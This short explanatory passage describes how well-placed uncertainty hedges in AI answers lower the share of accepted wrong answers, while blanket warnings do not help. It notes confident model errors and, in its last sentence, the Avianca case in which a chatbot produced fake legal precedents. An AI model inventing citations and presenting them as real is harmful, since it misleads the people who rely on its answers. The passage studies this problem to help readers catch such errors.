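Well-placed hedges reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 30% to 8%, while randomly placed hedges leave it at 30% and cause the reader to lose 28 correct answers. Adding a warning to every reply doesn't help readers choose between answers, and they will probably learn to skip it.

Even well-placed hedges don't help readers spot mistakes to which the model assigns a high probability, such as a birthplace guessed from an informative surname. To catch these, readers need evidence from outside the model. Citations are the easiest to check this way, which is why Avianca's lawyers could challenge the fake precedents within two weeks without knowing a chatbot had written them.
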